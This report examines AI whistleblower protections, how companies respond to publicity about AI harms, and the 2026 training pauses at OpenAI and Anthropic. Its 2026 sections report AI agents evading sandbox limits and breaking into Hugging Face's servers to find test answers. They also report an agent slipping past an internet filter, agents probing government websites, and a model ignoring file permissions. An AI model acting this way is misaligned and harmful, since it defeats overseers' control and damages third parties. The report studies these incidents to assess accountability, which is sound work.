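| Who can use it | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work |
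| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or a superior | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
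| Remedy | A lawsuit, a court order against retaliation, and legal fees | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; the job back, double back pay and damages | Set by each country; includes compensation and temporary court orders |

SB 53 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set about the same threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people in separate incidents would not qualify.

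The law also leaves out most of the workforce. An early draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but late amendments limited protection to employees who deal with serious risks. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) is sceptical of the law for this reason. A product engineer may notice a flaw before the safety team does, yet have no claim under the new rules if she is punished for reporting it.

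SB 53 is more favorable to the employees it does cover. An employee has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If one of the three OpenAI researchers brought such a case, the company might have to reveal the evidence it has kept private. But the researcher would have to rely on warnings given to managers or officials, because SB 53's list of recipients does not include outside researchers such as Greenblatt.

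The federal bill would close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

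Their prospects may then be better, because Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised closer oversight of AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But the Senate proposal from September would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, and it is unclear whether SB 53's protections for employees would survive.

European law is the only one of the three that protects some people who go to the press. It protects them if they have already reported a breach and the authorities have not acted in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. If they are dismissed, the employer has to prove that the dismissal had another cause. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. An engineer in San Francisco could send one, but if she were fired for it, a European court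 would have trouble getting her reinstated.

### An engineer who fears a legal launch

Suppose Alder is about to launch an assistant for home repairs. An engineer in San Francisco finds that it sometimes tells people a wire is safe to touch when it may be live. She expects this to cause several deaths a year. The launch is legal, and Alder's managers have decided a disclaimer is enough.

An employee at Alder earns $300,000 a year and has $1 million in unvested shares. If Alder dismissed her and she needed six months to find a similar job, she would lose $150,000 in pay and all the shares, or $1.15 million. If she thinks objecting carries a 10% chance of this, its expected cost is $115,000. She may still object, but many people would not.

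SB 53 would not protect her, because she builds products rather than assessing catastrophic risks. The danger would also not count as catastrophic under the law, because the assistant would electrocute people one by one rather than many in a single incident. California's older whistleblower law would protect her only if she had reason to believe that Alder was breaking a rule.

Under the federal bill, she could report that Alder was failing to respond to a specific danger to public safety, even though the launch was legal. If Alder fired her for it and she won her case, she could get her job back and $300,000, twice the pay she had lost. She would have to persuade the court to compensate her for the shares as well, which are worth far more than the pay. The court would probably rule long after the launch.

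She has a better chance of protection if Alder has lied. If the company had falsely told investors that the assistant had passed every safety test, she could report suspected fraud to the securities regulator, which protects such whistleblowers and can pay them a share of large fines. If Alder also sold the assistant in Europe, it might be breaking rules that require consumer products to be safe. In both cases, the law protects her because she is reporting a possible breach of the rules, rather than because the assistant may put lives at risk.

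If she instead found that a new frontier model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, SB 53 would cover the danger but still wouldn't protect her. A colleague on the risk team could report the same finding to the attorney general with full protection, so her best option might be to tell that colleague. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect either of them if they told a journalist.

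### What the companies promise

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give employees who work on risk an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. The company must give whoever makes a report monthly updates on its response, and must tell its directors and officers about the reports at least every three months. This at least prevents a middle manager from burying a warning, but only if the warning is about a catastrophic risk.

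Some companies promise staff further protection. OpenAI's 2024 *Raising Concerns Policy* offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to the authorities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also from 2024, promised a way to report breaches anonymously and, if necessary, take them to the board. It also said that Anthropic would not use bans on criticism to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Some of Anthropic's earlier exit agreements had contained such bans, and in July 2024 the company had to clarify that former staff were free to speak about safety.

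In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared seven developers in its *AI Safety Index*. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so only after the scandal over its exit agreements.

These policies are clearest about reports to managers and governments, but the October dispute was about conversations with outside safety experts. Anthropic addressed that problem more directly in October by agreeing to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. The exception would still cover some of the details at issue in the dispute over Astra, but employees at least know what they can't share.

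There is little good evidence on whether staff know about the internal channels or trust them. Most of what the public hears comes from people who have already fallen out with their employer. Rakova and colleagues conducted their interviews before any of these policies existed, so the interviews do not settle the question.

A 2026 petition suggests that many employees are willing to speak out together. Wang and 1,385 others asked the US government to slow the pace of AI development, and she guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading AI companies. A company can hardly fire that large a share of its staff, but the signatories were supporting a general policy, which is less risky than objecting as the only person who knows that a particular product is unsafe.

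## Whether companies respond only to the most visible crises

Microsoft began blocking some of Copilot Designer's prompts three months after an engineer objected to them, but only two days after he made his letters public. If companies usually behave this way, harms that never reach the news will go uncorrected, however many people they affect. Research on AI disputes, boycotts and abandoned algorithms links change to publicity, but almost all of it starts from cases that somebody had already reported.

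### How organisations responded in 43 disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues studied how people challenge AI systems and how the organisations behind them respond. They looked for cases in news reports, a public database of AI incidents and two earlier collections, one of which was the set of 40 cases studied in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024). Their database search for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit" returned 296 results. After removing duplicates and unsuitable results, they had 87 candidates.

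The researchers included a case only if identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation and acted on it, for example by suing or striking. General criticism online did not count. They stopped at 43 cases, when new ones no longer taught them anything about how such disputes work. Many of these cases concern governments, schools or hospitals rather than AI companies.

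One researcher coded every case using news reports, official statements and court papers, and two others each recoded half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence, and settled these by discussion. The cases showed six ways organisations resist their critics.

| Response | Example | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer it had misled |
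| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise, a robotaxi company, did not at first tell regulators that a car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet | California suspended its permit |
| Limit who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York | A court rejected the argument |
| Defend the system | Britain's prime minister called an algorithm that graded school exams "robust" | The government dropped its grades within days |
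| Withhold information | Idaho called its formula for home care budgets a trade secret | The state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula, but had not finished by 2026 |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse staff | It continued the monitoring during the appeal |

Pi and colleagues also identified five factors that affected what the critics achieved. Critics did better when the harm was concrete and traceable to a particular organisation, when they formed a coalition and attracted attention, when the organisation had a cheap alternative, and when a court or regulator could enforce a decision. The fifth factor was how critics framed the problem. Families suing Character.AI, for example, drew more attention to the risks by presenting their cases as a pattern.

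Publicity is only part of one of these factors, and Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for the lack of another. Data protection authorities in four European countries fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million. The violations were well documented and campaigners were active, but the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that European law does not apply to it.

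The results fall into four levels: a victim receives compensation, the organisation repairs or withdraws the system, a law or general practice changes, or little happens. Compensation alone does not correct a product. Arkansas, for instance, issued back pay to people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm. Character.AI, by contrast, changed its product before any family's lawsuit had ended, banning minors from open-ended chats.

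Four organisations reversed their decisions especially quickly. Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had left its frontline junior doctors out of the first wave of Covid vaccinations. The British government withdrew exam grades after its algorithm lowered nearly 40% of them. An American eating disorder charity switched off a chatbot that gave weight-loss tips, and the South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended one that produced hate speech. In each case it was clear who had suffered and who was responsible. The organisations could also return to human judgement or do without a chatbot.

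Other campaigns stalled despite public support. São Paulo's metro kept its facial recognition system, and Google kept Project Nimbus. In 2023, AI companies did not act on an open letter asking them to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Pi and colleagues point out that in these cases the harm lay mostly in the future, and that the demands threatened something the organisations valued, such as a binding contract or their main business.

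This contrast does not show how much publicity matters, because the organisations that gave way quickly faced publicity, obvious harm and a cheap alternative at once. It also leaves out some quick successes against harms that had not yet happened. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition, Google gave up Project Maven, and residents of Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, defeated a planned data centre. Pi and colleagues date each of these disputes to a single year.

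In August 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on people's devices for images of child abuse. Privacy campaigners objected, and Apple paused the plan the next month and later cancelled it. The dispute was in the news, but the software had not yet affected anyone. Publicity can therefore lead to a correction without a visible crisis, at least before a product launches.

### What boycotts and abandoned algorithms have in common

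*Boycotts and the bottom line* (Kellogg School of Management, 2011) describes King's data on 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the boycotts led to a concession.

The average target's shares fell by half a percent after the announcement of a boycott. If the boycott continued, they fell by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. For a company worth $100 billion, each of those days would cost shareholders about $700 million. BYU News reported that in an earlier study of protests, King and Sarah Soule found that the damage depended on media coverage and not on the size of the protest, though they had expected larger protests to do more.

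King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, distinguished market disruption, which makes it harder for a company to gain or use resources, from mediated disruption, which harms the company's image through third parties, especially the media. King measured market disruption by the fall in the share price. Demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought boycotts more coverage but did not directly affect share prices. Continuing coverage, however, led to further falls in share prices.

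Companies that *Fortune* ranked as most admired attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. King advised them to concede early, before the attention overwhelmed them. A company with a poor reputation has less to lose and can hold out longer.

Few of these boycotts resembled a dispute over a dangerous AI model. Only 9% were about problems with consumer products, while 23% arose from religious objections. One dispute, with Toyota, was about an advertisement rather than the safety of its cars. The campaigner Jesse Jackson said the advertisement reinforced racial stereotypes and demanded that Toyota withdraw it. Toyota did so and also announced a 35% increase in its minority-spending budget.

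Johnson and colleagues studied decisions more like withdrawing an AI product. They define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of harm it has caused or might cause. Of the 40 systems in their sample, organisations had abandoned 24 in at least one place.

The campaigns tended to go through the same phases, though not always in order. Someone discovered the system or its harm, critics gathered evidence and publicised it, and the owner responded and eventually made a decision. The owner then had to replace the system and decide what to do for the people it had harmed. Most owners did not reconsider past decisions. Most organisations that abandoned a system did so by choice. Courts and regulators could force others to stop, but this often took years.

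News coverage often made organisations respond faster. Oregon's welfare department had spent four years testing software to predict which children were at risk of abuse or neglect. Two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it, the department decided to stop. Johnson and colleagues also describe how Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for users with darker skin. The company did not respond until a tweet about the problem went viral.

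Johnson and colleagues name publicity as one of seven factors that influenced whether and how soon an organisation abandoned a system. The others were whether the people affected were its users, what its owner wanted from it, how many other systems depended on it, whether the public knew about it, whether outsiders could test it, and how the law treated it. Organisations abandoned consumer products faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. A standalone chatbot was easier to drop than an algorithm built into a bureaucracy. By the same reasoning, OpenAI or Anthropic would find it harder to withdraw a model that thousands of other companies had built into their software.

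Abandoned products did not always disappear. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another company later bought some of Geolitica's technology and still maintains versions of it.

### Why these studies cannot give a hit rate

Each of the three samples can produce a success rate, and the rates are very different.

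| Sample | How a case got in | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | Public records of a specific demand | Any change recorded at one of the first three levels | 30 of 43, or 70% |
| Johnson and colleagues | A call to abandon a system, with enough public information to build a timeline | Abandonment in at least one place | 24 of 40, or 60% |
| King | Coverage in at least one of five national newspapers | A concession | About 25% |

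Pi and colleagues chose their cases to show the variety of disputes rather than to be representative, so the first figure does not mean that challenging AI works 70% of the time. If 20 complaints about hiring software had failed for the same reason, including one would have been enough for their purpose. Their sample also overlaps with that of Johnson and colleagues, so the two figures are not independent.

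As with objections inside AI companies, quiet successes and failures are missing from all three samples. Activists do much of their work by monitoring companies and writing to them, without calling a boycott or filing a lawsuit.

This also makes it hard to measure the effect of publicity, because King could compare boycotts that received a lot of coverage with those that received little, but not with those that received none.

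### The Grok image scandal

In 2025 people could use Grok, xAI's chatbot, through its own app and website or through its account on X, the social network xAI owned. On X, anyone could reply to a photo of a woman and ask Grok to "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Some people asked for transparent clothes, sexual poses, or blood and bruises. Most of the targets were women and girls who had not consented.

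Such pictures had appeared since at least May 2025. In August, after xAI added a "spicy" setting to its image and video generator, consumer groups asked the American authorities to investigate. In late December, many more users began making the requests. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, analysed 20,000 of the images Grok made around New Year and found that about 2%, or roughly 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

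| January 2026 | Pressure | What X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | French ministers alert prosecutors, India demands a report within 72 hours, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X | Warned users that it would punish them for making illegal content |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline for a reply; Britain's prime minister says a ban on X is possible | Limited image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers |
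| 10–12 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom announces a formal investigation | No new restriction |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Said Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes |
| 15–16 | The first known lawsuit over the images; the Philippines blocks Grok | Promised the Philippines to remove certain tools |

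xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, used several of the tactics that Pi and colleagues describe. X blamed its users, and Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. The restriction on 9 January was a small concession. Lawmakers and victims called it "insulting" and "not effective", Nolan (2026) reported.

TechSpot (2026) pointed out that people who did not pay could still make such images in the separate Grok app, which did not post them publicly. The first restriction therefore did more to hide the harm than to stop it. This supports the view that companies respond to what the public can see. Anyone could find and count the pictures on X, which had made the scandal easy to report.

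The second restriction also covered paying subscribers, and in countries where such images were illegal, X blocked people from generating pictures of real people in underwear, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. The restriction came about two weeks after the scandal began, but roughly eight months after the first known cases.

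Government action is the most likely cause of the restrictions on Grok. LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) notes that their announcement followed California's investigation and several countries' decisions to block Grok. A company loses users immediately when a country blocks its product, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The images had also affected politicians directly. Carrier Management (2026) reported that one user had prompted Grok to make a sexualised image of Sweden's deputy prime minister.

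Investors and courts had put little pressure on xAI by the time of the second restriction. xAI raised $20 billion in the middle of the scandal. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the day after the restriction, and campaigners delivered letters that same day asking Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, so neither the lawsuit nor the letters can explain the restriction. But the prospect of lawsuits may have worried xAI before anyone sued.

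The restrictions only partly worked. TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that people could easily get around the new block, and the app and website could still make such pictures. The three Asian countries still restored access to Grok between 21 January and 1 February. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after receiving promises of better safeguards. By mid-March, only paying subscribers could use the image generator in the app and on the website. In June, people were still using Grok to make sexual images of real people, and the British politician Jess Asato sued over pictures of herself.

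### Emotional dependence and small errors

Some harms involve no single visible event for journalists to report. For example, a person may gradually come to depend on a chatbot for comfort and spend less time with friends. Many people harmed in this way would not call themselves victims.

OpenAI had evidence of this problem before it became a scandal. In March 2025 it published research with the MIT Media Lab that had followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT the most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

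In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that would be:

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week.

By then, OpenAI had started reminding people to take breaks during long conversations. In October it said it had trained its main model to encourage users' relationships with other people, and that it would test future models for emotional reliance before release. The training had reduced unsuitable responses about emotional reliance by about 80%, by OpenAI's own measure. Outsiders cannot check whether users became less dependent.

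OpenAI introduced the break reminders three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued the company over his suicide, so their lawsuit did not cause them. But newspapers had already reported on people drawn into delusions by long conversations with ChatGPT. The larger changes followed the lawsuit and a federal inquiry. Emotional dependence got attention partly because the most extreme cases involved identifiable people, though the changes may also have helped many people who never made the news.

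Users who depend on a chatbot may oppose a correction, as when customers who missed GPT-4o got OpenAI to restore it. A woman whose picture Grok has altered has no such reason to defend the product.

Small errors that affect many people are also easy to overlook. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about a discount for bereaved travellers. He complained and won compensation, and the airline corrected the system. A passenger who received the same wrong answer and simply paid the full fare would have had no reason to complain.

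Errors in hiring software are even harder to notice. In 2023 a job applicant sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen applications, claiming that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. The alleged harm is spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, and rejected applicants usually cannot tell why they were rejected. Workday argued that it only provided the software and that employers made the decisions. The court rejected this defence, but Pi and colleagues list the case as unresolved.

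Careful measurement can sometimes prompt a company to change a product without a scandal. Several hundred American hospitals used a model from Epic, a medical records company, to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers compared the model's warnings with hospital records and found that it had missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic later rebuilt the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. The problem attracted some news coverage, but no single patient's story had become a national scandal. The researchers could find the problem because they had access to the records, and few outsiders have comparable access to people's conversations with a chatbot.

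### Three explanations for the link with publicity

Publicity could make a correction more likely, either because doing nothing would hurt the company more or because managers would learn something they did not know. But publicity may have little effect, and severe harms may simply be more likely both to make the news and to get fixed.

A made-up example shows how the last explanation could mislead researchers. Suppose AI products cause 100 severe harms and 100 mild ones. Journalists report 80 of the severe harms and 20 of the mild ones. Companies ignore the coverage and correct 70% of the severe harms and 10% of the mild ones.

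Reported harms: (80 × 0.7) + (20 × 0.1) = 58 corrected out of 100

Unreported harms: (20 × 0.7) + (80 × 0.1) = 22 corrected out of 100

Companies could correct reported harms more than twice as often as unreported ones even if the reporting had no effect. To test whether reporting made a difference, a researcher would have to compare reported and unreported harms of similar severity.

| Explanation | What publicity adds | What company records would show |
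|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A cost for doing nothing | Managers knew about the harm but acted only once it was in the news |
| Information | Facts that managers lacked | Managers learned of the harm from the news, or acted just as fast after private reports |
| Severity | Little or nothing | Managers corrected equally severe harms at the same rate, whether or not they made the news |

The Copilot Designer case suggests that Microsoft responded to pressure rather than new information, because it had known about the engineer's complaints for months. The Grok case also suggests pressure, since anyone at xAI could have seen the pictures on X, though managers may not have realised how many there were. Epic's case fits the information explanation better. OpenAI's quick return to the old version of GPT-4o after users mocked its flattery fits both explanations, because the users' posts embarrassed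 the company and showed it how bad the problem was.

The severity of the harm does not explain every company response. In 2020, people noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. The harm was mild compared with a suicide or a missed case of sepsis, but their examples spread widely. Twitter promised to investigate and stopped using the software for most photos the next year.

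Research on software security comes closer to separating the explanations, because researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately before they publish it. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that, at any given moment, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public. Companies also fixed more severe flaws faster, so both pressure and severity seem to matter. But publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, which makes a fix more urgent even for a company that does not care about its reputation.

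A similar study of AI products would need a list of harms that did not depend on the news, such as a random sample of the complaints a company received. For each harm, researchers would need to know when the company learned of it, when it first made the news, if ever, and when the company changed the product. People who had not seen the coverage should rate the severity of each harm. Existing databases of AI incidents cannot provide such a list because they rely mostly on published reports.

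Researchers could also study times when bigger events crowd out other news. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg did this in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007). They found that the US government was less likely to send help after a natural disaster abroad if it happened during the Olympic Games, which have nothing to do with how much help people need. If AI companies were also slower to correct harms that came to light during an election or a war, publicity would probably be part of the reason. Researchers would still need the companies' records of what managers already knew to tell whether the news had put pressure on them or informed them.

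## The training pauses and withdrawn releases of 2026

The accidents that developers of frontier models fear most are larger than any harm a chatbot has caused so far, and most have not happened yet. Demands to hold back a frontier model also threaten the company's main business. Pi and colleagues found that campaigns tend to stall under these conditions. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and OpenAI withheld a major model shortly before its planned release.

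### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, pursuing long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and away from one another. They got around both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

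Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI could have discovered the attack much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a forbidden message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not know how significant those observations were. They fixed some of the security flaws and let the tests resume. About eight weeks passed between the first observations and the discovery of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

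The warning did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests, and as far as is publicly known, nobody overruled an employee who wanted to stop them. Greater bargaining power for staff therefore might not have helped.

OpenAI also had precautions it had not used. It found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. Its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company made these corrections only after a public crisis.

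### More than 1,100 employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the total later reached 1,386.

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a pause. They also did not name a model that any company should delay.

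Company leaders supported the employees' open letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the idea in a company statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These leaders were asking the government to make it easier to delay models, though they could have delayed one themselves.

Their reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better by refusing. Suppose that Alder, the fictional AI company, and one rival each decide whether to delay a model. If both delay, each gains $1 billion because a costly accident becomes less likely. If only one delays, it loses $3 billion in sales to the other. If neither delays, nothing changes.

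| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder delays | Alder gains $1 billion | Alder loses $3 billion |
| Alder releases | Alder gains $3 billion | No change |

Alder does better by releasing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and give up the $1 billion that each could have had. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing industry consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone.

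That was too pessimistic about short delays. Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training without waiting for anyone else.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety. It wrote that the effort came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

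OpenAI linked the changes to the break-in and to the abilities of its next model, Astra, which it thought might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after discovering what its agents had done.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the following day.

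OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This meant those models would stop using software tools, even inside the company.

News agencies explained this second pause differently. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, said the trigger was the agent's escape on 20 September. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents over the summer, disclosed only hours earlier, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both may have mattered. Which was decisive is important because outsiders had not yet seen the escape, whereas the website incidents had already embarrassed OpenAI in front of the people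 who could regulate it.

OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it is unclear when it did. In late October, House Democrats were still asking it to keep some models paused. By mid-November, METR had agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests the run was under way or about to begin.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

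On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. An agent with this fault might change files that its user had told it to leave alone.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a company will hold back a valuable product before it harms anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to OpenAI's main model, not a side project like ChatGPT's adult mode. OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30 billion from investors at the time, and a new model would presumably have helped.

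The timing is less impressive when judged by the kind of harm rather than the particular model, because other OpenAI agents had already exceeded their permissions at Hugging Face and on government websites. With the public and Congress watching, another break-in would have been hard to excuse. The Journal's account does not show whether OpenAI would have reacted the same way to the same test results a year earlier.

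OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Businesses are unlikely to trust an agent with their files if it ignores instructions about which ones it may touch. No investor or customer is publicly known to have asked for the delay, but the company could see for itself that the fault would hurt sales.

By early December, OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2. If GPT-6.2 is better at staying within its limits than the predecessor OpenAI shelved, the company used the delay well; otherwise it only postponed the risk by a couple of months. Outsiders would need comparable test results for both models to know.

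### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should improve more slowly. He said AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had been hurt, but he feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

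Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would bring them in too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

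Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei published the essay. His resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei did not give it as a reason. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. A promise to slow down seems unlikely to attract investors who want growth, though it might reassure those who fear a disaster. An essay is easy to publish, so a better test was whether Anthropic would delay a model.

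Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pretraining would start in January instead, a delay of at least six weeks.

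In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It would delay pretraining further if the improvements were inadequate in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic had also postponed the launch of some models and full internal use of an advanced one.

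The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's listing papers that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The November delay is weak evidence against that conclusion. It is also evidence against the view that a company short of cash for computing must always hurry, although Anthropic had just raised tens of billions of dollars and was less short of cash than before.

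Six weeks is not long, however, and customers could still use every existing Claude model. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. Companies postpone technical projects for many reasons and have an incentive to cite safety because it reflects best on them.

The effect of competition is clearer in another measure. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He seems willing to accept a much longer wait if his rivals have to accept it too.

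Amodei believes that staff can put pressure on Anthropic's rivals. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that these companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. This would be a form of exit in which the company learns why it was rejected. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

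### What moved each decision

The companies gave the reasons in the middle column, except the one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported. The reasons in the last column are inferences from timing and incentives.

| Decision | Stated reason | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities | News coverage and the employees' letter |
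| Anthropic's pause, August | Improving security and alignment | Its own break-ins and OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's pause, September | An agent's escape during training | The disclosures about government websites |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Fear of another public incident, and business customers' needs |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Improving security and alignment, with no particular incident | Coxon's warning, possible new laws and money from the listing |

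Investor pressure is not among the stated reasons, and no investor is publicly known to have asked for a pause. Courts also played little direct part. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. Both of the company's pauses had already been announced, though its lawyers may have expected a suit.

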